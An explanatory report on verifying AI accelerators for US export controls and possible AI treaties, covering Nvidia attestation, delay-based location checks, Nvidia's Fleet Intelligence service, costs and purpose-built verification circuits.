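# Software checks or built-in silicon for verifying AI chips, and how chip design times bear on the choice

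## Where a check can sit in an AI chip, and what it has to prove

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the heavy parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best-known kind. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful accelerators, chiefly to keep them out of China. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank, explains that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has gone abroad. There are also proposals for future international agreements on AI development, under which states would want to check what their rivals do with such chips. Researchers have suggested addressing both problems by drawing some of the evidence from the chip itself.

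A check that runs as software can work on chips already in use, and a rule-writer could have one within months. CNAS counts country-level location checks among the measures that companies could introduce immediately. A check that needs purpose-built circuits has to wait for a new chip design and then for the new chips to reach data centres. An earlier CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work just to harden their chips adequately against tampering. Going from specifying a feature to having it in a useful share of working chips takes longer.

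The installed base, meaning all the accelerators in use at a given date, keeps growing. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that chips without hardware verification mechanisms are harder to govern and that every year of delay adds to their number. A treaty signed some years from now would have to work with the chips then in use, so the choices officials make today for export rules also partly determine what that treaty could verify.

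The verifier is the party that needs convincing, whether a manufacturer, a government or a treaty body. The owner has the chip in a data centre and controls the computer around it.

### The layers, from the circuits up

An accelerator sits in a server next to an ordinary processor, the host, which runs an operating system and sends it work. The accelerator also contains several small processors that start the chip, manage it and protect its memory, but do none of the AI arithmetic. Nvidia publishes little about them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how they work in the H100, a GPU of Nvidia's Hopper generation, by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. Some of the account is inference, and the paper marks it as such.

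The bottom layer consists of fixed circuits and the boot ROM, a short program in read-only memory that runs when the power comes on. In the H100, the boot ROM of one small processor checks the signature on that processor's code before the code can run. On some boards, a separate security controller makes the same check from outside. Nobody, including Nvidia, can alter this layer in a finished chip, so any change has to go into a new design before tape-out, when the design goes to the factory.

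During manufacture, each H100 gets a unique secret key, called the Device Identity Key, burned into fuses that cannot be reset. According to Gu and colleagues, only one of the chip's security processors can read it. The manufacturer can choose a different key for the next chip, but it cannot replace the key in a chip it has shipped. It can publish a notice that it no longer vouches for that key, which takes effect on a server and does not change the chip. The fixed circuits, the boot code and these keys together form the silicon root of trust, on which every later security check depends.

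Firmware is the low-level code that runs on the accelerator's small processors. Some of it is stored in flash memory on the board, and more comes with each release of Nvidia's driver, which copies it onto the chip at start-up. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, describes how the chip checks for Nvidia's signature before any firmware runs, and how hardware then blocks changes to the loaded code until the next reset. So only Nvidia can write firmware that the chip will accept, and it can do so as fast as it can prepare a software release. Firmware is the only layer inside the chip that can be added after sale and that the owner cannot rewrite, which is why so many proposals for quick action use it.

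The owner still decides whether to install the release. To address this, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-end chip that would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date. Current chips have parts of that design, and CNAS thought most of the rest could be added with moderate effort.

The driver is ordinary software on the host that the operating system uses to run the accelerator. Nvidia writes it, but the owner controls the host and can modify the driver in an afternoon, because Nvidia has published the source code of its kernel modules (the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system). In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported compiling and loading an altered kernel module and finding that Nvidia's integrity check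 still passed. According to the reply, the check covers the firmware in flash, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip, but not the driver itself.

A monitoring agent, a program that collects readings from the chip and sends them elsewhere, may run above the driver. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence includes such an agent. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company said in November 2026 it would require specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. A monitoring agent's publisher can update it within days, and it can run on chips sold years ago if they can supply the data. However, the chip's owner can delete the agent or replace it with a false one.

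The last layer is the remote server that receives and evaluates the evidence. Whoever runs the server can change the rules overnight for every chip that reports to it, and a chip's owner cannot interfere without breaking into the server. But the server can only evaluate the evidence that reaches it through the layers below.

### One attestation, step by step

Attestation connects the bottom of this stack to the top. It produces a signed statement of a chip's identity and the code it has loaded, which someone can check remotely. Nvidia's version, as Gu and colleagues traced it on the H100, has five basic operations.

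1. The verifier picks a fresh random number and sends it, through the driver, with a request for a report. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reply with a recording of an old report.
2. The chip assembles its measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data in such a way that any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. The H100's report has room for 64 of them, covering items such as firmware components and configuration settings.
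3. The chip signs the report. It uses an attestation key that it derives by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, so that the key depends both on which chip this is and on what code the chip started with.
4. The verifier checks whose signature it is. The Device Identity Key vouches for the attestation key, an Nvidia certificate vouches for the Device Identity Key, and so on up a chain of five certificates to Nvidia's own root certificate. Three of the five reach the verifier through the driver, which the owner may have altered, so the verifier throws away the root certificate it received and uses its own copy. It also asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
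5. The verifier fetches from Nvidia the list of correct fingerprints for that firmware version and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

(In practice Nvidia's tool validates the certificates before it requests the report. The logic is the same.)

If everything matches, the verifier has good reason to believe that a specific, genuine Nvidia chip was running Nvidia-approved firmware when it answered. The report does not include the chip's location, how much computing it has done, or which model it was working on.

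Location needs a second ingredient, which is time. In a delay-based location check a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place, sends the challenge and times the signed reply. If the reply comes back after a time *t*, the chip can be no further away than

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

where *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, puts the speed of a ping over the internet at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or some 200,000 kilometres a second. A reply after 10 milliseconds then places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cautious verifier would use the full speed of light, which loosens the limit to 1,500 kilometres but leaves the owner no faster route to exploit. The owner can always delay a reply, and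 the chip then merely looks further away than it is.

The arithmetic holds only if the reply comes from the chip in question. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an owner who can read the private key out of one chip could load it into another device near the landmark server. That device would answer every challenge correctly while the first chip ran in a forbidden country. The test therefore depends on owners being unable to read the fused key at the bottom of the stack.

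Checking how a chip is being used requires the host's help. The relevant technology is confidential computing, a set of chip features that shield code and data from the machine's operator and attest that the shielding is on. The shielded area is called a trusted execution environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how, on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, a remote party checks two statements together, one from the host's Intel processor about the software in the shielded virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself. This also closes the gap that the forum user found, because the driver runs inside the shielded machine, where the Intel processor can measure it. A verifier who wants to know what program is running has to trust both Intel and Nvidia, and the owner has to agree to run the work in this mode.

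### Why "software or silicon" is a matter of degree

People usually class the timed location check as a software measure because it needs no new circuits. But it relies on the fused key for a signature and on the boot ROM for assurance that untampered firmware is handling the key. O'Gara and colleagues define "hardware-enabled mechanisms" broadly enough to include such a check, since their definition covers functions that rely on hardware but may need only a firmware or driver update to switch on. Nvidia can describe its monitoring service as optional software that customers install, and say that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, even though the service's integrity reports carry signatures that trace back to a key in the silicon.

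A useful way to compare checks is by how far down the stack they reach. A software agent that looks up the server's internet address and sends it to a regulator depends on nothing below the operating system, and a competent owner can forge its output. If the agent forwards a signed attestation, the owner can suppress the message but cannot forge one without the key. Firmware that signs a timed challenge also limits how far the chip can be from the challenger. New circuits might store the key in a form that resists extraction in a laboratory, or count the chip's operations so that no firmware could falsify the total. Some physical measures don't change the chip's design, such as a secure enclosure, a casing around a chip or server that reveals or responds to attempts to open it.

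Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that today's chips contain useful security circuits. The main disagreement is whether circuits that Nvidia designed to protect its customers are good enough to verify what a chip's owner does with it, when that owner may try to defeat them.

Nvidia wanted to reassure customers such as a hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud company. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the goals as preventing the host from reading or altering the customer's code and data, and preventing simple devices clipped onto the wiring from leaking them. The customer wants a true report, and the adversary is the cloud company or an intruder in its systems. In verification, the adversary is the chip's owner, who runs the host and may also be using the chip, so there may be nobody on site who wants the report to be true.

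Much of the protection still carries over. Gu and colleagues list the attacks that Nvidia's design has to withstand, including attacks by an opponent who controls the host's operating system, rewrites the GPU's flash memory, intercepts its traffic and removes the card from the machine. An owner trying to deceive an export official would begin with the same steps. This overlap is a reason not to dismiss current chips just because nobody designed them for governance.

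Protection against serious physical attack does not carry over. Nvidia puts "sophisticated physical attacks" outside its design goals, and CNAS observed in both its reports that commercial products of this kind are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Gu and colleagues consider opening the chip's package to probe its insides difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is probably enough protection for the hospital. An owner with thousands of chips, however, can ruin some while learning the technique. Because every chip has its own key, he would then have to repeat the extraction on each chip he wanted to move.

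Another difficulty is that the chip may stop replying. Nvidia's design does not guarantee that the chip will stay reachable, since whoever controls the host can cut its network or its power. A customer would notice the outage and complain to the cloud company, but a verifier who gets no reply cannot tell whether the chip has been smuggled or is broken. For replies that come too slowly, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume the worst whenever a measurement fails to rule it out. The same rule would cover replies that never come. It works only if someone can then act on the assumption, by sending an inspector, refusing further sales, or withholding a licence without which the chip slows down or stops.

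Confidentiality and verification conflict over performance counters. In full confidential mode, Nvidia switches off the GPU's counters because an outsider could use them to infer what the customer is computing. But a verifier who wants to know how much computing has taken place needs a measurement of that kind; O'Gara and colleagues propose signed readings of clock cycles or similar quantities. A signed running total would reveal far less than detailed counters and might satisfy both the customer and the verifier. Someone would have to design it, in firmware if the existing counters are trustworthy enough, or in new circuits otherwise.

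### Export enforcement and treaty verification

What a check has to prove depends on its purpose. An official enforcing export controls needs to know whether a chip has left the country where it is allowed to be. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A weekly location check accurate to the country would have exposed the move soon afterwards. Even an imperfect check is useful, because a chip that stops responding gives investigators a lead, which they now often lack.

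The official is also on good terms with the manufacturer. If Nvidia says that a certificate is genuine, the US government has little reason to doubt it, and Nvidia's sales records show which chips should be reporting. American lawmakers have left the choice of technique open. In the Chip Security Act, the term "chip security mechanism" covers software, firmware, hardware and physical means, at least in the March 2026 committee text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to put the Act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

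Treaty verification means getting a rival state to believe a claim. The claim may be about location, quantity (how much computing went into a training run, or how many chips worked on it together) or use (such as whether a cluster was training a new model or serving an old one). O'Gara and colleagues write that governments making a treaty would need mechanisms that neither side can evade. Chinese inspectors may also have to examine evidence from American data centres, and American inspectors evidence from Chinese ones.

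Nvidia put the key in the chip, and it signs the firmware, publishes the list of correct fingerprints and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. Customers who use another company's verification service still depend on Nvidia. Intel's service, for example, checks an Nvidia GPU by passing the evidence to Nvidia's own server and relaying the verdict. An American export official can regard this as a convenience, but a Chinese inspector would be relying on a company subject to the laws of the state under inspection. The inspector would also have reason to distrust firmware because Nvidia can still change it in chips already sold. That is firmware's great advantage, but it means a later release could carry Nvidia's valid signature and report falsely.

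A treaty inspector must also worry about chips that never report. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner may declare some of the machines used in a training run and conceal others, and attestations from the declared chips will not reveal the hidden ones. An export official can compare the replies with a list of what Nvidia sold abroad, but the inspector needs a count of every relevant chip the other side possesses, including old ones that cannot attest and chips from other manufacturers.

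## The case for starting with software on existing chips

Supporters of software checks are mainly concerned with the current smuggling of chips that have already left the factory. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing the company's chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said the diversion happened far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. In May 2025 he had told reporters that there was no evidence of any diversion. That same month, AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimated that tens of thousands of chips were being smuggled each year.

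Paper records and site visits have not stopped the diversion of AI chips. US prosecutors accuse people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the alleged scheme relied on falsified paperwork and dummy server shells, and that the real hardware was sent onward after inspections. A dummy server may pass a physical count, but it cannot sign a fresh challenge with the key of the chip that should be inside.

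Circuits built into future chips would not help with machines like these. A software check could cover many of them, and smugglers would have to deal with it immediately. Governments could still ask for better hardware later. The idea has attracted both conservatives and people worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Dorsey (2026) counts delay-based location checks among the most promising remedies in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, also campaigns for them.

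### The timing check in numbers

If signals travel at the speed of light in optical fibre, a chip whose signed reply arrives after *t* milliseconds is within about 100*t* kilometres of the landmark server.

Suppose a company has bought accelerators for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 320 kilometres from the landmark server in Singapore. Over fibre, the server can get a reply from the chips in just over 3 milliseconds at best. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. A signed reply after 8 milliseconds puts the chip within 800 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out mainland China. The owner might have built a radio link that is faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow for the full speed of light and accept only replies that arrive within about 13 milliseconds. That leaves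 an honest data centre in Kuala Lumpur roughly 10 milliseconds for indirect cable routes, network equipment and the chip's own work.

The chip's own computation could use up much of that margin. Each millisecond it spends computing a signature adds 100 kilometres to the bound, or 150 at the full speed of light, unless the verifier knows for certain how long the computation must take. Designers can avoid this by splitting the job into two steps. First, a full attestation with no tight time limit establishes that approved code holds a fresh key. That code then answers the timed challenge with a short signature.

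The owner cannot use a relay to hide that a chip has moved. If he moves it to Shenzhen and leaves a computer in Kuala Lumpur to receive its messages, that computer cannot answer a new random challenge by itself. It has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the delay reveals the move. Satellite positioning cannot replace this timing check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

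All of this assumes that the signing key has not left the chip, that the landmark server is where the verifier thinks it is, and that the server's clock is accurate.

Ordinary network trouble produces false alarms rather than false clearances. A congested line in Kuala Lumpur might push some replies past 13 milliseconds, but the verifier can repeat the test and keep the shortest time. One fast reply is enough to establish where the chip was at that moment.

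The margin depends on distance from China. Malaysia and Singapore are far enough away for a comfortable threshold, but Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A landmark server there would need to receive a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, or 1 millisecond under the cautious assumption, which leaves almost no time for routing and signing.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a think-tank article in support of the bill, describes a version that combines timings from a dozen or more landmark servers into an estimated position. It gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (roughly 100 kilometres) and infers that the method would almost always identify the right country. That is plausible for Malaysia, but half the estimates are off by more than the median, and an owner can shift an estimate by delaying some replies more than others.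 The owner cannot make any reply arrive sooner than physics allows, so a verifier who suspects the owner should rely on the upper limits on distance that the reply times set, and treat the estimated position as a hint.

### Demonstrations on the H100, and what Nvidia said was possible

A small team of data-centre security specialists has built a working prototype on the H100. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, generalist software engineers built it in a few weeks from publicly available software, and it ran inside the chip's confidential-computing protections. Transformer adds that the team ran its landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service, so they did not require new buildings or machines.

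The prototype worked on an H100 without new circuits, even though Nvidia did not design the chip to prove its location. This is good evidence that chips on the market already have the necessary key and signing functions. According to Transformer, James Petrie, a compute-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, reached the same conclusion from Nvidia's documentation. The demonstration is weaker evidence that the method would work against smugglers, because the people operating the chip wanted the test to succeed.

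Supporters also cite Google. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips across its data centres for security purposes. This shows a company can run such a system on a large scale. But Google owns both the chips and the data centres, so it has no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

Accounts of what Nvidia told Washington conflict. Former congressional staff told the news site Semafor that in 2025 the company dismissed the location requirement as impossible, reportedly arguing that it would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would still be easy to fool. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays their account. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that in technical conversations Nvidia's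 representatives reacted with words to the effect of "yes, of course we can do it". Infobae, which relays the interview in Spanish, notes that by Foster's account they never put anything in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster is a sponsor recalling an unrecorded conversation, and the staff members are anonymous, so neither account is strong evidence on its own. Some public evidence supports Foster's version. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". But Infobae reports that in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, still opposed the bill's requirements as untested and possibly unworkable.

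By then Nvidia had a product for locating chips. Its existence is better evidence than anyone's memory of a meeting, and it weakens the claim that locating chips would require entirely new technology. It does not refute the separate claim that owners could easily fool the tracking.

### How a monitoring service became an export control

Reuters revealed the product in December 2025. Nvidia had shown it privately but not released it, according to the version of the report in Free Malaysia Today. It was software that customers could choose to install, built mainly to let them track the performance of large GPU fleets. It would use the chips' confidential-computing features and estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official compared the accuracy to that of other internet-based location services. Blackwell chips would get the software first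 because they have more attestation features than the older Hopper and Ampere chips. Nvidia was still looking at options for those older chips.

Nvidia published its own description the next day, presenting the tool as an opt-in service for keeping data centres running. The service displayed power spikes, overheating and failing parts. Customers could view their GPUs worldwide or by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. Nvidia stressed that the agent could only read data and could not change how a GPU was configured. The post contained nothing about smuggling or timing. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not comment on using it against smuggling.

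In this form the tool had little value for enforcement because operators who did not want to be located could decline to take part, as Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

Nvidia made the service, by then called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. In November it began to require enrolment from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which Nvidia could withhold from companies that refused. Nvidia did not say whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

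On 30 November Nvidia announced a wider requirement, under which some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the company would also check customers' sites after delivery, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Three days later, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed the technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

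Within a year, Nvidia had made an optional maintenance tool a condition of doing business for some customers, without changing any chips. This is the best practical example so far for the software-first view. It also suggests that the obstacle in 2025 was at least partly commercial, since the announcement came just before Huang had to answer to Congress.

The 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers are only about twice the number missing from the records for one customer, Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under criminal investigation in the United States. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025 alone. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had left about 50,000 chips out of the Megaspeed sales it disclosed to the US government. Freedom Bunker relays both findings. The 100,000 total also doesn't separate chips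 in Southeast Asia from chips in American data centres, where diversion is a much smaller concern.

### What Nvidia has disclosed about finding a chip

The monitoring and integrity parts of Fleet Intelligence are well documented. An operator obtains an enrolment token, installs the agent and runs a command that connects it to Nvidia's service. According to the README for a March 2026 version, the agent monitors power, temperature, clock speeds, memory, network use and installed drivers, among other things (Nvidia, 2026). The code is open source, so outsiders can see what the agent collects.

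The service checks the integrity of the GPU and its firmware using Nvidia's standard attestation. Nvidia said in its May 2026 technical post that these checks run daily or on demand. Customers can also download an inventory, optionally sorted by compute zone, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*.

Location is much less clear. Nvidia's installation instructions show that the operator types in the compute zone when enrolling a machine, so the zone is self-reported. Location does not appear in the README's list, and the May post describes no method of establishing it. The main public account of the timing method is still what an unnamed official told Reuters in December 2025. When Nvidia announced the November requirement, it did not give a start date or explain how audits would verify location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud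 esteri* (2026). It also did not disclose penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

The most important open question is whether the chip itself signs the timed reply. Suppose instead that the agent on the host computer exchanges timed messages with Nvidia's server, while the GPU signs a separate integrity report once a day. An owner could then ship the GPU to China and leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the timed messages and pass on the GPU's daily report. Nvidia would receive a fast reply from Malaysia and a valid signature from a genuine chip, but no evidence that the two came from the same place. If the chip signs the timed challenge, directly or through attested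 code, this trick fails and the owner has to extract a key. Nvidia could settle the question by publishing the protocol, which it could do without revealing any secret key.

Limited coverage of older chips is another weakness. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but it offers attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Ampere chips such as the A100 are not on the list of supported hardware. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* describes the limit as applying to attestation "for the fleetint use case". The independent prototype relied on signed reports from the H100, so the silicon does not explain why Fleet Intelligence lacks attestation for Hopper.

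The omission matters because traders have dealt heavily in the older chips. The New York Times, as cited by Transformer, reported that vendors in Shenzhen openly sold H100s, and Tom's Hardware reports that the research group C4ADS traced A100s and H100s through regional trade routes. In principle, a software check can cover H100s already in use, but Nvidia's version so far gives them only monitoring that an owner can fake.

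### What it would cost

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI governance think-tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the best-known cost estimate. It concludes that a delay-based check in software alone would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

Transformer also attributes to IAPS an estimate that a full system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier, smaller figure, which may cover a limited scheme or, as Transformer presents it, only the software work. Renting cloud servers like those in the H100 demonstration could reduce the larger figure.

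Either way, the cost is small compared with the value of the chips. Megaspeed's 17,544 processors were worth about $787 million, or about $45,000 each. Even $12.5 million a year would come to only $125 a year per chip across the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. Federal spending looks modest too. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts spending under the bill at about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress appropriates the money. That estimate covers the whole Act, whichever technique companies choose, and excludes the companies' own costs.

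The alternatives need more labour. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version of the bill's text, would have allowed periodic site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, or pings to a trusted landmark server. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, reportedly found the ping to be the cheapest option. Infobae reported that finding, citing MIT Technology Review, which judged the ping the hardest of the permitted methods to evade.

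The ranking makes sense because each inspection takes up an inspector's time, whereas a landmark server can challenge thousands of chips at little extra cost. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would otherwise do the inspections. A later IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), describes the bureau as short of money and reliant on outdated technology.

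### Why an imperfect check might still deter

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports starting with software, concedes that location checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof mechanisms designed into the chip. But it argues that such mechanisms would probably require much more research and development, and that in the meantime a ping inside existing confidential-computing protections would be a cheap and powerful deterrent.

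Its argument is most convincing for large operations. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggled consignments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. If each chip has its own key and must sign its own timed replies, someone who diverts 10,000 chips must defeat the check 10,000 times or explain why the chips have stopped replying. The verifier's costs hardly rise with the number of chips. A buyer with eight stolen GPUs has a much easier task, but eight GPUs matter far less to the balance of computing power between countries. The argument weakens if someone finds a software flaw that can be exploited on every chip without extracting any keys.

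A software flaw would be easier to repair than a mistake in silicon. If the first version of a location check turned out to accept relayed messages, Nvidia could publish a version that required the chip's signature and refuse reports from the old one. The landmark servers' operators could tighten a threshold the same day. The chip's owner would still have to install the new version, so the verifier would need a way to require it, such as making the next delivery conditional on installation.

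Avellar recommends the delay-based check as a first line of detection. An anomaly would prompt a video inspection or a visit, so the government could reserve both for suspicious sites. On this view, a check is worth having if it makes cheating harder.

Avellar acknowledges that the check doesn't work on a chip without power, such as one in a crate or a warehouse. According to Transformer, smuggling typically happens in transit, through shell companies that re-export the goods and then disappear. An exporter could require each chip to report from its approved site within, say, 60 days of delivery. If none did, officials would learn only then that something was wrong, and the shell company might already have gone. The check would seldom recover that first shipment, but it would stop the same people from ordering another under the same name, and investigators would know which reseller to question.

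Opponents doubt that the method will work outside a demonstration. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law calls geolocation techniques brittle and untested at scale, and warns that owners can easily fake any location a device reports for itself. Trade associations want the method validated globally before Congress requires anything. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system globally without first deploying it.

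Physics sets the limit on distance, but only a large trial can show how often honest data centres would miss the threshold. That rate matters because officials who faced thousands of false alarms would soon ignore them. Fleet Intelligence could serve as that trial. Nvidia has more than 100,000 enrolled GPUs and could publish reply times, failure rates and the results of attempts to fool the system. The trial could begin in Malaysia and Singapore, where the distances are favourable and much of the suspected diversion takes place.

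Avellar also suggests that verification methods developed for export controls could later help monitor international agreements on AI, and that enforcing the controls would let governments test them first. Landmark servers, chip registries and experience with false alarms might all carry over. An agreement with China would, however, have to overcome Chinese suspicion of American location checks. After American calls for location verification, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained backdoors, according to Free Malaysia Today.

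## The case for building verification into new silicon

The software checks described so far are aimed at smugglers, who have to hide from the chip's manufacturer and at least one government. Supporters of purpose-built circuits are concerned with a harder case, a government that owns the chips and is secretly breaking an AI treaty it has signed. Such a government can keep the chips for years in buildings it guards and can spend far more than a smuggler on defeating a check. O'Gara and colleagues note that covert evasion could bring large economic or military advantages.

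A treaty check has to be reliable even when the chip's owner wants to falsify the result. Software on the owner's host doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does signed firmware if the government under inspection can compel the manufacturer to issue a false release. The remaining option is fixed circuits, which an owner can defeat only by physical attack, usually one chip at a time. The verifier still has to believe that the circuits do what their designer claims, which is a separate problem between rivals.

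Some advocates of firmware acknowledge this limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that disables chips in unauthorised places, but presents it as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips and says it would not be perfectly secure. An export office would count halving the number of smuggled chips as a success, but a treaty that failed to cover half of a rival's chips would be close to worthless.

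Treaty proposals often include such circuits, though few rely on them alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four include on-chip verification mechanisms, four include kill-switches, and six include at least one of these. Seven include on-site inspectors. One of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists on-chip mechanisms alongside cameras, inspectors and measurements of power and network traffic. It would let the treaty's executive council disable chips remotely when the council could not verify compliance. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that reliable checks on chip activity would make such shutdowns unnecessary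 and lower the cost of monitoring, which would make states more willing to sign.

### What each circuit would prove

The most basic requirement is a private key that the chip generates internally and never releases. A signature made with that key proves which chip produced a message. Software can also generate keys and make valid signatures, but whoever controls the computer can copy a key held in software. If a factory machine generates the key and copies it into the chip, the owner may be unable to read it, but the verifier has to trust that nobody at the factory kept a copy. O'Gara and colleagues therefore prefer to generate the key on the chip and put only its public half, which can check signatures but not make them, in a registry. They also describe putting the private half in a small separate module that only does cryptography, because engineers have a better chance of proving that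 a simple component is free of known kinds of flaw. The module will sign any data it receives, true or false, so its inputs need protection too.

Boot code built into read-only circuits cannot be changed, so it establishes what ran first. An ordinary program can check firmware signatures just as well, but it cannot establish that nobody has altered it, and a second program added to check the first could have been altered too. Read-only circuits can also fix whose signature the chip accepts. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed a licensing scheme that kept the regulator's public key in the firmware, so the manufacturer could have replaced the key by signing a new release. If the designers wire the key into the chip, the manufacturer cannot change it after production.

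An owner can evade the check by installing an old, genuine version of the firmware that lacks it or has a known flaw. To block this, the chip needs a counter that records the oldest version it may run and can only go up. If software keeps the counter in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory and restore it later. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the old record's signature is still valid. A row of fuses is a safer place for the counter because nobody can easily restore a blown fuse. Petrie wanted the chip's attestation report to include the counter's value, so that a regulator could see that the old versions no longer worked.

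Fuses suit rare events, such as firmware releases. For a running total of arithmetic, O'Gara and colleagues suggest fast memory that the chip copies to flash at intervals, perhaps hourly. A capacitor would store enough energy to save the latest value when the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power just before each hourly copy and keep most of that hour's work off the record.

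That total has to come from a meter the owner cannot control. AI chips already count arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips, so that programmers can find faults and tune performance, but the user can reset these counters. A secure meter would reset only when permitted, such as when a licence is renewed, and would send its readings to the signing module by a protected route. Software can count the jobs it dispatches, but the owner can send work by a path the software doesn't monitor.

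Petrie chose to measure clock cycles, which every AI chip can count, but a cycle count shows only how long the chip was running and so sets an upper limit on the work it did. Several meters together provide more information, and tampering with one may leave its readings inconsistent with the rest. Even accurate meters do not directly show whether a chip was training a new model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that recognised AI training from such measurements with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but adds that nobody has systematically tested them on disguised workloads.

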